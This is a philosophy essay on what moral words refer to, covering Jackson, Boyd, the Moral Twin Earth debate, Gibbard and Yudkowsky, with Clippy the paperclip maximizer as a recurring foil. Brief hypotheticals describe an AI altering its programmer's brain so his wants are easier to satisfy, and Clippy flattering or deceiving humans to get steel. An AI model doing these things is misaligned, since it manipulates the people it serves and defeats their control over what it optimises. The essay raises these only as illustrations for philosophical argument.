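One starts by gathering platitudes, which are claims so obvious that accepting them is part of understanding the moral words. Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, gives one of Jackson's examples, that typical intentional killings are wrong. With two more, we have a very small moral theory:

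1. Typical intentional killings are wrong.
2. No act is both right and wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is right are usually somewhat inclined to do it.

Next, one replaces each moral word with a variable for a property, using *R* for "right" and *W* for "wrong":

1. Typical intentional killings have *W*.
2. No act has both *R* and *W*.
3. People who believe that an act has *R* are usually somewhat inclined to do it.

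Finally, one looks for a pair of properties that makes all three lines true together. If there is exactly one such pair, "right" refers to the property that takes the place of *R*, and "wrong" to the one that takes the place of *W*. The definition is not circular, even though the original platitudes explained "right" partly in terms of "wrong", because the second step removed all the moral words.

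Three platitudes are far too few to pick out rightness and wrongness. Let *R* be the property of pleasing most of one's neighbors and *W* the property of angering most of them. These properties fit all three platitudes, since killings typically anger the neighbors, no act both pleases and angers most of them, and people are usually somewhat inclined to do what they think will please their neighbors. But rightness is surely not popularity with the neighbors. To rule this out, we would need many more platitudes, about promises, fairness, blame, courage and so on.

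People's present moral opinions conflict, so we would also need to remove some. Jackson therefore used the theory that people would reach if they reflected fully on their current opinions and discussed them critically, which he called mature folk morality. On his account, moral words refer to the properties that fill the roles in this theory, even though nobody has yet written it down.

Philosophers have classified Jackson's view in different ways. Sinhababu (2018), in *Ethical Reductionism*, lists him among those who think moral words have analytic definitions in other terms. Heathwood discusses him with philosophers who compare moral properties to water, because finding out which property fills a role takes investigation. Both descriptions are partly right, since the meaning of the words settles what the role is but not which property fills it. This also distinguishes Jackson's view from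 Richard Boyd's, on which a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it.

### If reflection leads to different theories

Jackson wrote of a single mature folk morality because he believed that people who reflected fully would converge on the same theory. He also thought that ordinary moral thinking includes a commitment to this convergence, since we would hardly bother to argue about morality if we didn't think enough reflection could resolve the argument. Arguing shows that people hope for agreement, but it's weak evidence that they would reach it.

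Jackson accepted that if people would not all converge on one moral theory, rightness would be relative to a moral community, meaning a group who would converge from where they now stand. Suppose that two communities agree on the three platitudes today. After full reflection, one would conclude that people may break a promise whenever this does slightly more good than keeping it, and the other would conclude that they may not. Members of the first community speak truly when they call such an act right, and so do members of the second when they deny it. Their words refer to different properties even before anyone reflects, because the reference depends on the theories they would eventually reach. They could argue for years without being able to tell whether they were talking about the same thing, much as two speakers in 1750 could not tell H2O from XYZ.

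"Right" can't refer to both communities' properties at once. If "right" and "wrong" each covered what either community applied them to, the same broken promise would be both right and wrong, which the second platitude rules out. Sinhababu quotes Jackson's remark that jade turned out to come in two forms, nephrite and jadeite, and that we concluded that there were two kinds of jade, not that there was none. Sinhababu suggests that goodness might likewise be pleasure, friendship or any of several other things. But the two communities' case differs from that of jade, because each community rejects some of what the other calls right, while a jeweler can accept both stones as jade.

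Clippy is a much more extreme case. Its word fits the platitude that connects "right" with motivation, and nothing is both clippy-right and clippy-wrong. But killing is clippy-wrong only when it gets in the way of making paperclips. Clippy does not start from human moral opinions, so we have no reason to expect reflection to lead it to the same theory as ours. On Jackson's account, then, the two words refer to different properties. We could try to make them refer to the same thing by keeping only the platitudes that hold for both words, but these put very few constraints on what right acts are like, so too many properties would fit them.

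### Whether a new definition changes the subject

Strawson's complaint about changing the subject applies most strongly to Brandt and Railton, who openly proposed new definitions. Suppose someone wonders whether it is right to report a friend to the police, and Railton tells her which choice would be rational if she counted everyone's interests equally. She might answer that this is interesting but was not her question. Railton expected this reply and wrote that no definition can close such questions, because definitions cannot be proved or disproved, but that some of the questions are more disturbing than others.

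Railton himself allowed that some people might be made so that they need something repulsive to flourish. Where this involves cruelty, he preferred to say that it is good for them but morally bad. A reader who thinks cruelty could never be good for anyone may feel that Railton is no longer talking about what is good for a person. He could reply that the reader has confused what is good for a person with what is morally good.

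The usual defense of a new definition is that the word still serves its old purpose. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, compare moral concepts to the concept of mass. Physicists replaced Newton's concept with one that draws on general relativity, and one might think they now have a better concept of the same thing. This would explain why later research continues earlier research and how earlier and later physicists could disagree. McPherson and Plunkett conclude that reformed moral concepts might also keep the old topic.

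The defense works well for mass because the old and new theories give almost the same results at everyday speeds, and physicists largely agree on what they need the concept to do. People use "right" for several purposes: deciding what to do themselves, settling disputes in a way that others can accept, and criticizing people who don't care about others. Brandt's definition of "good" is best suited to deciding what to do. Railton's definition of "right" is suited to settling disputes and to criticism, but it allows that some people have no reason to do what is right.

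We can't use what "right" is for to tell whether it shares a topic with the paperclip maximizer's word, "clippy-should", until we know which use of "right" matters. If "right" is for deciding what to do, clippy-should is for the same thing, and defining either word as "whatever best serves the agent's ends" would keep its topic. If "right" is for settling disputes impartially, clippy-should was never about that topic.

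McPherson and Plunkett also distinguish between describing the moral concepts we have and deciding which ones we should use. They count Railton's definition as a proposal about which concept to use, and they point out that philosophers commonly treat it as a rival to theories that only describe the concepts we have. Linguistics and psychology can help show how people now use "right", but showing that they should use it differently requires an argument about what they ought to do.

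Their discussion of subjectivism shows why this matters. Suppose subjectivism makes real moral disagreement impossible, and it is important for people to be able to disagree. Subjectivism could still be correct about how our words work, in which case we would have a reason to change them so that the truth of a moral claim no longer depended on the speaker's attitudes. Similarly, it might be useful if "right" and clippy-should referred to the same property, but that is no evidence that they do.

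Strawson's complaint therefore succeeds against anyone who presents a reforming definition as a discovery about what "right" already refers to, but it is much weaker against someone who only proposes using the word in a new way.

But we need a standard for judging a proposed definition. McPherson and Plunkett hope that some standards have real authority, because otherwise the best we could say for a standard might be that it endorses its own use, which they would find disappointing. The human would judge a definition of "right" by how well it served people, while Clippy would judge it by how many paperclips resulted. Clippy might adopt Railton's definition when talking with humans if this helped it get the steel.

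## The Moral Twin Earth argument (1991 onwards)

Jackson thought that "right" refers to whatever fits the moral theory people would accept after full reflection. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd proposed instead that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word, as H2O regulates our use of "water". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered him in a series of articles, beginning in 1991, that imagined a second Earth where a different property regulates the use of words that sound like our moral words.

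### Boyd's causal theory

*Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism* (Geirsson 2005) quotes Boyd's definition of reference. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include rough procedures for recognizing instances, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts.

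"Water" fits this definition well. People drink, boil and freeze H2O, discover that some of their beliefs about "water" are wrong, and correct them. Over time their beliefs become truer of H2O but not of gin, so the word refers to H2O.

According to *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024), Boyd suggested that a cluster of things that satisfy human needs regulates our use of "good" in its moral sense. The cluster includes love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, physical recreation and the enjoyment of art. Suppose a village thinks it is bad for girls to learn to read. A few girls learn anyway, and the neighbors notice that they manage their own affairs better and raise healthier children. If the village then changes its mind, its beliefs about what is good will describe Boyd's cluster more accurately.

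In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) lists several attractions of this kind of theory. It lets people with very different moral beliefs talk about the same property, and lets one person keep talking about that property after changing their mind. It also lets "good" refer to a natural property even if Moore's question stays open. The drawback is that "good" might refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" did, if no suitable property regulates our use of it.

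Boyd was writing about human speech, but we can extend his theory to Clippy. Clippy applies clippy-should to whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips, and it corrects itself when it makes a mistake, such as choosing a cheap alloy that snaps. Its beliefs about what it clippy-should do become truer of maximizing paperclips, but not of anything to do with friendship or health. So clippy-should refers to maximizing paperclips, and the human and Clippy can both be speaking the truth about the steel.

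### The argument

Horgan and Timmons tried to show that this kind of result is unacceptable when the two parties are more alike. Moral Twin Earth is nearly the same as Earth, and its people use a word that sounds like "right" to evaluate actions and institutions. But different properties regulate the use of the two words. On Earth, the property comes from a consequentialist theory, on which an act is right if it has the best results. On Moral Twin Earth, it comes from a deontological theory, on which some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good.

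Suppose that a man dying after a car crash asks his doctor whether his daughter survived. She did not, but the doctor tells him that she did, and he dies happy. An Earthling says that the lie was right, and a Twin Earthling says that it was not. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its speakers' use of it.
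2. One property regulates the use of "right" on Earth, and a different property regulates the use of the same-sounding word on Twin Earth.
3. So if Boyd's theory is true, the two words refer to different properties.
4. If the two words refer to different properties, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are talking past each other about the doctor.
5. But they are not talking past each other. They disagree.
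6. So Boyd's theory is false.

In Putnam's story, the travelers have nothing left to disagree about once they learn that their words refer to different liquids. But when we learn that different properties regulate the two uses of "right", it still seems that one of the speakers must be wrong about the doctor. Horgan and Timmons inferred that "right" does not get its reference the way "water" does.

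They also put the point as a revised open question argument. If competent speakers learn that H2O regulates their use of "water", they treat the question "Is H2O water?" as settled. If they learn that pleasure regulates their use of "good", they can still wonder whether pleasure is good. Sayre-McCord thinks this version is misleading, because a person can know the word "water" perfectly well without accepting any theory about how it refers, and so could treat the question about H2O as unsettled too.

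The same method works against many theories besides Boyd's. It takes whatever a theory says fixes the reference of "right" and imagines a people for whom the same thing picks out a different property. Horgan and Timmons later used it against Jackson's theory. Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes the argument as a threat to any naturalist moral realism that gives moral words definite enough referents.

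Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the two words for "right" refer to the same property. Both might refer to nothing, which is close to what Horgan and Timmons believe. Some philosophers, including Geirsson, reject the fourth step because they think people can disagree even when their words refer to different things.

### Whether the intuition extends to Clippy

Horgan and Timmons made the Twin Earthlings very similar to us, and later writers added more similarities. According to *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, the Twin Earthlings use their word to reason about well-being and to commend actions and attitudes. They usually do what they call "right", they treat it as especially important when deciding what to do, and they feel guilt and shame when they do what they call "wrong". They also accept that two acts can differ in rightness only if they differ in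 some other way.

Clippy shares only some of this. It does what it thinks it clippy-should do, and nothing matters more to it in a decision. It also accepts that if one use of the steel is clippy-right and another is not, the two must differ in some other way, such as how many paperclips they yield. But it thinks about well-being only when well-being affects production, and it has no reason to feel guilty about wasted wire if guilt would not bring the wire back. It might blame a supplier to get a faster delivery, but it would use flattery instead if that worked better.

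We can turn a Twin Earthling into Clippy one step at a time. Start with someone who says the doctor's lie was wrong, and suppose they never feel guilt. They still seem to disagree with us about the lie. Next, suppose they don't resent anyone for lying, even to them. Finally, suppose they don't care what lies do to people, and call this one "wrong" only because the doctor wrote a note about it and used up a paperclip. They now seem to be talking about something other than wrongness, although no single step clearly makes the difference. The practical conflict remains at every step, because we would still give the doctor opposite advice.

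Sayre-McCord considered a community almost as strange as Clippy. Their words "right" and "good" guide their actions, but something other than what is right or good regulates how they use them. He thought it would be a mistake to translate these words as our "right" and "good". We would still disagree with them, but if they had no concern at all for what is right and good, he thought the disagreement would best be described as a conflict in attitude, in which we think they should be concerned and they "don't give a damn".

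If he is correct, someone can accept that we disagree with the Twin Earthlings about what is right but deny that we disagree with Clippy about it. The Moral Twin Earth argument would then refute Boyd's theory without giving us any reason to reject what the theory implies about Clippy. To get a stronger conclusion, one would have to claim that two words with the same practical role have the same reference, even without guilt, blame or concern for anyone's welfare. Many people's intuitions about the Twin Earthlings don't support that claim, because the Twin Earthlings have all three.

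### Doubts about the intuition

Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argued that Horgan and Timmons left their example underdescribed and that it loses its intuitive force once the details are filled in. For instance, we don't know what would happen if the two peoples argued about the doctor for a hundred years. If they learned from each other and ended up agreeing, both peoples' beliefs might have been getting truer of the same property all along, and on Boyd's definition their words would then have referred to the same thing. If neither side ever changed its mind, however well it understood the other's reasons, it would be less obvious that they were discussing a single question.

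Merli also argued that we have reason to revise our first judgment once we take the example's stipulations seriously. We may imagine the Twin Earthlings as people like our neighbors and forget that a different property regulates their words. Horgan and Timmons can reply that they mention this difference before asking for our judgment, and that the two peoples still seem to us to disagree.

A realist could also accept the result that Horgan and Timmons find implausible, that the two peoples do not disagree about what is right. Rubin (2014) discusses this option in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*. The result is easier to accept if we can explain why the two peoples seemed to disagree. Jorn Sonderholm used Boyd's own theory to offer such an explanation in 2013, and concluded that our intuitions about the case are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons (2015) replied in *Exploring Intuitions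 on Moral Twin Earth* that the best explanation of these intuitions gives us reason to trust them.

It was also unclear how many people have these intuitions. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, was surprised that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of replies. Philosophers who work on moral disagreement may not be typical, since they have heard the story many times and know which theory it is meant to refute.

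In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Levy writes of the "(allegedly) moral terms" in the story. The word "allegedly" matters because describing the Twin Earthlings as having moral views about what is right already translates their words into ours. A defender of Boyd could then say that the two peoples disagree only because the storyteller gave them the same word. The argument has to begin with a neutral description of how the Twin Earthlings talk and act, and it should still seem to us that they disagree with us.

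Merli's third suggestion was to combine realism about moral judgments with a different account of "the last ought before action", the one that settles what to do after weighing all the considerations. On this view, "right" on each planet describes a natural property, and the properties may differ. But someone who concludes that they ought, all things considered, to tell the lie is expressing something like a decision, not describing anything. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling can therefore conflict over what the doctor should do even if each speaks truly about what is "right".

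Clippy-should is by definition the word that settles what Clippy does, so it corresponds to the last ought before action and may not correspond to "right". A human who knows that an act is right can still ask whether to do it, but Clippy never asks whether to do what it clippy-should do. If Merli's suggestion is correct, it would be a mistake to look for a property that clippy-should refers to, and we should compare it with whatever a human says last before acting.

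### Sayre-McCord on moral kinds

Sayre-McCord agreed with Horgan and Timmons that we disagree with the Twin Earthlings, but he thought a theory much like Boyd's could explain this disagreement. Any sample of water belongs to many kinds. The contents of a bucket may be H2O, something to drink and something a farmer collected this morning. We rely on natural science to determine which of these kinds "water" refers to. Even if every sample we had found had been liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, "water" would not refer to whatever is liquid at that temperature.

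He argued that, for "good", the best moral theory determines which kind matters. Suppose that the things that lead Earthlings to say "good" are all pleasures, while those that lead Twin Earthlings to say it are satisfied preferences without pleasure. A psychologist would classify these separately. But if both are instances of goodness according to the best moral theory, then goodness regulates the use of both words and the two peoples are talking about the same thing. Horgan and Timmons's second premise is only that different natural properties regulate the words, which leaves open whether one moral property regulates both.

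Sayre-McCord supported this with a prediction about hedonists, who think that goodness just is pleasure. If he is right, a convinced hedonist should say that Twin Earthlings whose word responds to something other than pleasure are not talking about goodness, just as we say that XYZ is not water. He thought that people who refuse to say this also tend to reject hedonism. He also pointed out that such cases arise on Earth. Utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls use different tests for whether an institution is just, yet we think they hold competing views about justice. On his account, we think this because we assume that all their tests developed in response to samples of justice, or perhaps of injustice.

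But the Twin Earthlings will have their own moral theory. We can expect chemists on both planets to sort liquids in the same way, but moral theorists on Twin Earth might reject the theory that moral theorists on Earth think best. Each side would say that its own kinds are the ones that matter. Sayre-McCord can answer that the best theory is the correct one, whatever either side believes. That would help only if we already knew what makes one moral theory correct for both peoples, which is close to our original question.

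His account also suggests a test for Clippy. A person who applies "gold" to anything that glitters may still be talking about gold, as long as they would change how they use the word after learning more about the things they call gold. If nothing they could learn would change how they use it, their word probably refers to whatever glitters. Clippy could read every work of moral philosophy and go on applying clippy-should to the same things, so on this test clippy-should doesn't refer to what is right. A Twin Earthling might pass the test, since they may be willing to reconsider the doctor's lie.

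### Dowell on judging other languages

The philosopher J. L. Dowell granted that we have the intuition but denied that it is evidence about what our words mean. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (Dowell, 2014), she pointed out that when Putnam asks whether XYZ is water, he asks English speakers to apply their own word to a new case. Horgan and Timmons instead ask whether an English word means the same as a word in an imaginary language, which nobody answering speaks, or whether speakers of the two languages could contradict each other.

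If anyone who understands "water" must know, at least implicitly, what makes something water, that would explain why our judgments about XYZ count as evidence. But someone could know this without knowing which similarities between "water" and a foreign word are enough for them to share a meaning. Similarly, someone can be competent with "elm" without being able to say whether a word in an unknown language means "elm". Dowell saw no reason to think that people who understand "right" have the extra ability to judge whether a foreign word shares its meaning.

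She also argued from how children learn words. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many learned from a single encounter. A blind child who knows water from bathtubs and sippy cups can use "water" as competently as a sighted child who lives by the sea, though they recognize water differently. Children learn moral words early too. If understanding "right" required knowing when a foreign word could be used to contradict it, a small child would need the skills of a linguist studying an unfamiliar language.

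As an alternative, Dowell adapted the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. Millikan compared words to the splash a beaver makes with its tail to warn other beavers. Most splashes are false alarms, but a splash still means danger, because taking cover helps other beavers only when there is danger. If moral words work like this, whether we can disagree with the Twin Earthlings depends on the history of their words and ours, and a speaker who understands "right" perfectly well may know nothing about that history.

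One reply is that we judge disagreement across languages all the time. If a French speaker says that the doctor acted badly, an English speaker can disagree without studying the history of French. But the English speaker relies on dictionaries, interpreters and long contact between the two countries. For the Twin Earthlings, we have only Horgan and Timmons's description, and they stipulate that different properties regulate the Twin Earthlings' moral words and ours.

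Another reply is to describe two groups who both speak English, so that nobody has to judge an imaginary language. Dowell accepts speakers' judgments about their own language as evidence. But Boyd can say that a single property regulates "right" for all English speakers and that one group misapplies the word, so this example is less of a problem for him than Moral Twin Earth seemed to be.

Dowell's argument also removes some of the evidence on the other side. If our sense that we disagree with the Twin Earthlings is not evidence of what the two peoples mean, neither is our sense that Clippy is talking about something else evidence of what Clippy means. We would need a theory of what fixes reference before we could say anything about either case, and people who disagree about that theory could no longer appeal to their intuitions about the cases.

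*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* avoids the problem by giving one person both concepts. Simon is switched between Earth and a planet where people use a concept with the same role as "ought", but where a different property regulates it. On a causal theory, he could acquire both concepts without noticing. Suppose he remembers thinking on Earth that he ought to visit his sick mother, thinks on the new planet that he ought to visit a sick friend, and concludes that there have been at least two visits he ought to make. If he has used two concepts, his reasoning is invalid, although he reasons and acts exactly as he would if he had used one. This seems wrong even without any claim about disagreement between speakers. But Putnam's Twin Earth has the same consequence for someone who reasons about lakes of H2O and XYZ, and philosophers who already accept it for "water" may be willing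 to accept it for "ought" too.

### Horgan and Timmons's own view

Horgan and Timmons thought their example supported the view that moral judgments do not describe moral facts. Stevenson and Hare had held a similar view, but in *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* (2000) Horgan and Timmons added that moral judgments are genuine beliefs and that people who state them make genuine assertions. In *Gripped by authority* (2018), they called a version of their view "non-reductive irrealist expressivism".

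On their account, a person can be committed to the same possible state of affairs in two ways. If I believe that the steel will go into ambulances, I have an is-commitment to its going there, and if I believe that it should, I have an ought-commitment to the same thing. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling have opposite ought-commitments about the doctor's lie, so they disagree in belief. Their words don't have to refer to the same property for this to happen, because an ought-commitment is a belief that doesn't describe an act as having a moral property.

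It is less clear what Clippy believes on this account. If an ought-commitment is just a state that settles what someone tries to bring about, Clippy has one and disagrees with the human about the steel. But Horgan and Timmons also emphasize that we experience moral reasons as having authority over us. Clippy might follow clippy-should without any such experience, and then it might have no moral beliefs that conflict with ours.

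Björnsson and McPherson (2014), in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, discuss a more general form of this difficulty. If moral judgments are attitudes, we need to know which attitudes are moral ones. A person who dislikes a football team, but doesn't think its players behave immorally, doesn't disagree morally with someone who thinks the team's conduct is beyond reproach. Björnsson and McPherson report Merli's (2008) argument that this weakens the case against realists. Unless noncognitivists can say what makes an attitude moral, they have not explained why the Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree morally and don't simply want different things.

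### Gibbard on disagreement in plan

Suppose that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows everything about what is right and everything about what is "right" in the Twin Earthlings' sense. She finds that the doctor's lie was right in our sense but not in theirs. If she were the doctor, she would still have to decide whether to lie. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a book by Timothy Williamson, uses a visitor like this to argue that the conflict between the two communities matters for deliberation, because someone who knows both sets of facts must still decide which to consult.

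The American philosopher Allan Gibbard started from this kind of question in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). He proposed that to think one ought to do something is, roughly, to plan to do it. People can plan for situations they will never face, including being another person in that person's circumstances. The Earthling plans to tell the lie if she is ever in the doctor's position and the Twin Earthling plans not to, so they disagree in plan regardless of which properties regulate their words.

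Gibbard thought this was more than a clash of preferences. If I planned last night to confess and decide this morning to keep quiet, I have rejected my earlier plan. I can likewise treat another person's plan for a situation as an answer to what to do there, and accept or reject it. Two people who each want the last seat on a bus have conflicting aims, but they may agree that each should try to get it. They disagree in plan only if they have different answers about what to do in the same person's situation.

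This complicates the case of the steel. The human plans to build ambulances, and Clippy plans to make paperclips. But whether they disagree in plan also depends on what the human plans to do in the event of being Clippy, with Clippy's desires and nothing else to live for. If the human would still plan to build ambulances, they disagree about what Clippy ought to do. If the human would plan to make paperclips, wanting nothing else, they agree about that and are only competing for the steel. Most people have probably never considered the question, but on Gibbard's account their answer determines whether they think Clippy ought to act differently.

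Gibbard also allowed that some natural property makes an act the thing to do. If the human and Clippy have conflicting plans for every situation, they disagree about which property this is. On his theory, "ought" and clippy-should could therefore concern the same thing, and one party could be wrong about it, though only someone with a plan can say which.

The words "morally wrong" are different. In earlier work, Gibbard had explained that to call an act wrong is roughly to think that it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry. The Twin Earthlings can disagree with us about when those feelings make sense. Clippy can too, but only if it has views about when to feel guilty, and it would presumably think that one should feel guilty whenever guilt leads to more paperclips.

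## Yudkowsky's account of "right" as a fixed computation (2008)

Gibbard explained what it is to think that one ought to do something, but he left open which acts one ought to do. In *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that "right" refers to one definite property, which is too complicated for anyone to write down. He approached it by asking how human brains come to label some things as right. This is a question for cognitive science and can be answered without making moral judgments, but he thought the answer would make it easier to see what moral judgments are about.

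### The planning machine

Suppose a child is strapped to a railroad track and a train is coming. Pressing a button would pull a string, which would flip a switch, which would stop the train. If it is right to save the child, then, other things being equal, it is right to press the button. Rightness passes backward from a result to whatever causes it. Yudkowsky wrote that when he was a moral skeptic, he could imagine that human life had no value, but it never occurred to him that rightness might not pass backward.

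The chain of justifications has to end somewhere. A mugger could say that you should give him your wallet because then he would have your money, and he should have your money. His second "should" needs as much support as his first. If we keep asking why someone should press the button, we eventually reach a terminal value, such as the child being alive.

Yudkowsky then described a simple machine that plans in the same way:

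1. It starts from the actions it could take and works forward, labeling every situation it could reach.
2. It starts from the situations in which the child lives and works backward, labeling everything that leads to one of them "leads-to-child-living".
3. When the two sets of labels meet, they mark out a series of actions that would save the child, and the machine carries it out.

It doesn't matter what the programmer calls the labels. The machine would work just as well if the first one were "Xybliz".

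Whether pressing the button has the property of leading to the child's living is a matter of fact. The fact is partly empirical, because it depends on how the button is wired, and partly logical, because it depends on what the search procedure outputs for a button wired that way. The machine could get it wrong if it had inaccurate information about the wiring.

But the property is not an extra physical ingredient of the button. Yudkowsky compared it to the remainder when we divide a number by five. People who couldn't count might still see this remainder at a glance, so that a group of 17 objects looked to them like a group of 2. They would be wrong to think that objects carry remainders the way objects carry electric charge. They would still be right that 17 objects have the same remainder as 2, and anyone who said that 17 had the same remainder as 3 would be wrong.

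### The human criterion

Yudkowsky thought that "should" plays the same role for humans as the label "leads-to-child-living" does for the machine, except that humans care about many more things, including whether everyone survives, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and whether there is justice. He called the whole criterion the rightness function.

The function also includes arguments that a person hasn't heard but that would change their mind. Suppose a judge favors long prison sentences but would change her mind if she heard a certain argument about how much of a criminal's life depends on luck. If she would still accept that argument after hearing all the counterarguments, her rightness function already includes it, and her present opinion is mistaken. Yudkowsky regarded his current values as an approximation of those he would hold after hearing all the arguments.

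He added that this holds only to the extent that such an extrapolation is coherent. If the judge's final views would depend on which argument she heard first, her word might not refer to any single function. "Right" could then refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", or the question of whether an act is right could have an answer for some acts but not others.

Nobody can write down their rightness function, partly because it is too large and partly because people don't know what is in it. Yudkowsky argued that this is no reason to doubt that they have one. He asked how a person who knew nothing at all about morality could rule out that it consists of doing whatever Emperor Ming says. Anyone who rejects that rule is already applying some standard.

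A person can examine any one of their moral intuitions and reject it because of the others, so the standard is not a rule to trust one's feelings either. Yudkowsky imagined a person who offers their disgust at interracial marriage as a moral intuition. He would answer with an ordinary argument, such as that the marriage doesn't hurt anyone if both partners consent.

### The pill that makes someone want to kill

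Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of function to avoid the view that a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. Without this distinction, his account could be another version of that view. A two-place function takes a person and an act, and returns a verdict on the act by that person's standards. A one-place function takes only the act. Similarly, we can ask whether a joke is funny to Fred, or apply one particular sense of humor to the joke without mentioning anybody.

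J(*p*, *a*) is the verdict on act *a* by the standards person *p* has at the time, and R(*a*) is the verdict of the rightness function. Yudkowsky imagined someone slipping him a pill that makes him want to kill people. The pill changes J(Yudkowsky, killing) from "wrong" to "right", but it doesn't change R(killing), because R doesn't take a person as an input. R's verdict still depends on whether anyone died and whether people are happy, so killing is still wrong. Yudkowsky said that if he went out and killed people after taking the pill, "something other than morality would be controlling my actions".

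Yudkowsky's account gives morality some of the independence from our opinions that moral realists want. Even if everyone took the pill, it would still be wrong to kill people. Jane and Eric could not make a similar claim, because they only reported their own attitudes toward eating meat.

The pill does change what "right" refers to when Yudkowsky uses it afterwards. In the comments on a later post, a reader called Jadagul said that if he held a different moral system, he would believe in it exactly as he believes in his present one. Yudkowsky replied that Jadagul would instead believe, correctly, that the new system was "frooter" than the others, which is different from believing that it was better. By the same reasoning, if Yudkowsky took the pill and then said "killing is right", he might be speaking the truth in his new language.

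The pill case is like Putnam's remark that lakes of XYZ contain no water, whatever the people there call the liquid. It shows only what one speaker's word refers to when he talks about an imagined situation, so it doesn't settle whether two speakers who both say "right" are referring to the same thing.

### Two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a summary of the account: "I should X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. This is close to Brandt's definition of a rational desire. Yudkowsky rejected Ord's summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008), using two calculators. When you press "2", "+" and "3", the first is designed to calculate 2 + 3, and the second is designed to calculate what it will itself display. The first calculator is wrong if a circuit burns out and it displays 6, but the second can't be wrong, since whatever it displays is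 the correct answer.

Yudkowsky thought Ord's summary made people like the second calculator, because whatever a fully informed person decided to do would then be right. He argued that people are more like the first, because they ask how to keep others from getting hurt, not what they themselves are going to decide.

He illustrated the difference with an artificial intelligence whose programmer tries to give it the principle "Do what I want." Suppose it scores one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly wants and two for each unit of something the programmer strongly wants. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, the machine can score much higher by altering his brain so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms. The programmer then gets enormous quantities of what he wants, but people who hear about this plan do not think it sounds like a good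 future. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that we don't judge futures by whether their inhabitants get what they want.

A defender of Ord's summary could say that "I" means the speaker as he is now, before any pill or brain surgery. The summary would then agree with the rightness function in both examples. But on the summary, saving the child would still be right because I would try to do it, whereas on Yudkowsky's account it is right because the child lives, and what I would try to do is only evidence about what is right.

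### The answer to Moore

Yudkowsky also answered Moore's open question argument. He said that if we replace "good" in "Why is it good to be happy?" with what it stands for, we get something like "Why does happiness match the list of happiness, survival, justice, individuality and so on?" This is like asking why 4 = 4, which has no informative answer. Asking "Why is it right to flip this switch?" is like asking why 2 + 2 = 4, which does have one. He thought the lack of an informative answer was why people find it so hard to say why happiness is good.

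The rightness function as a whole requires a different answer. Yudkowsky compared "right" and "that big function" to pointers, which in programming are pieces of data that tell the computer where to find other data. Two pointers can lead to the same place, and someone who has not followed them may not know that they do. If we could replace "right" and "that big function" with what they stand for, we would get an enormous sentence of the form A = A. Nobody can do this, so people can wonder whether the function is right even if the identity is true.

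People can hesitate over a correct definition of "second cousin", and Yudkowsky's definition of "right" might fill a library. The question would therefore seem open even if he were correct, so Moore can't use its openness to refute him. But the definition's length also means that nobody has confirmed the identity by writing out both sides and comparing them.

Every true identity, including "Water is H2O", has the form A = A once we replace each expression with what it refers to, so this form doesn't show that the two expressions have the same meaning. The comparison with pointers therefore supports the claim that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same thing, but Moore could accept this and still insist that they mean different things. Yudkowsky only needs the claim about reference here, since we are asking what the words refer to.

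### Analysis, discovery or reform

Yudkowsky's account is hard to place among the definitions of Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Jackson. In some ways it looks analytic. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a later statement of the theory on LessWrong, the website that took over his posts, describes the function as "analytically identical" to the result of extrapolating our current way of making decisions. One way to extrapolate it is to ask what we would decide if we knew more.

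This makes it similar to Jackson's view, which he and Philip Pettit also set out in *Moral Functionalism*. People use folk morality, like the rightness function, without being able to state it in full. But Jackson began with claims that a whole community accepts, whereas Yudkowsky began with one person's thinking and then gave reasons to expect other people's to be similar.

The word "analytically" also seems to conflict with his rejection of Ord's summary, since extrapolating my decisions sounds much like asking what I would do if I were fully informed. In a comment collected on the LessWrong page *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, the philosopher Richard Chappell proposed reconciling the two by distinguishing what a word refers to from what fixes its reference. On his account, the speaker's idealized desires fix which property "right" refers to, but the property consists of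 the things desired, which are seldom desires themselves. "Water" gets its reference in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that he was happy to say his moral claims were not about language use, brains or desires.

On this reading, the account is also partly like chemists' discovery of what water is. How "right" gets its reference is part of its meaning, but finding out what it refers to takes investigation. The account is less complete than the chemists' discovery, because Yudkowsky only argued that there is some function for "right" to refer to and described a few parts of it.

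Yudkowsky thought his account left morality mostly as it was, and that people could go back to the moral arguments they were having before. The exception was the hope for moral arguments that would persuade any possible mind. He said people who held this hope would be disappointed, because there are too many possible kinds of mind. He didn't think this was a great loss, since even if a light in the sky told us that pain was good and that we should kill babies, it would still be up to us whether to obey it.

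Chappell thought Yudkowsky had given up something too important. When another commenter said he had learned as a child that the tooth fairy was really his mother, Chappell replied that the commenter had actually learned there was no tooth fairy. He thought saying morality exists "as a computation" was a lot like saying the tooth fairy exists as one's mother. He wrote that a person who doesn't believe in objective morality should say there is no morality, which he called a respectable position.

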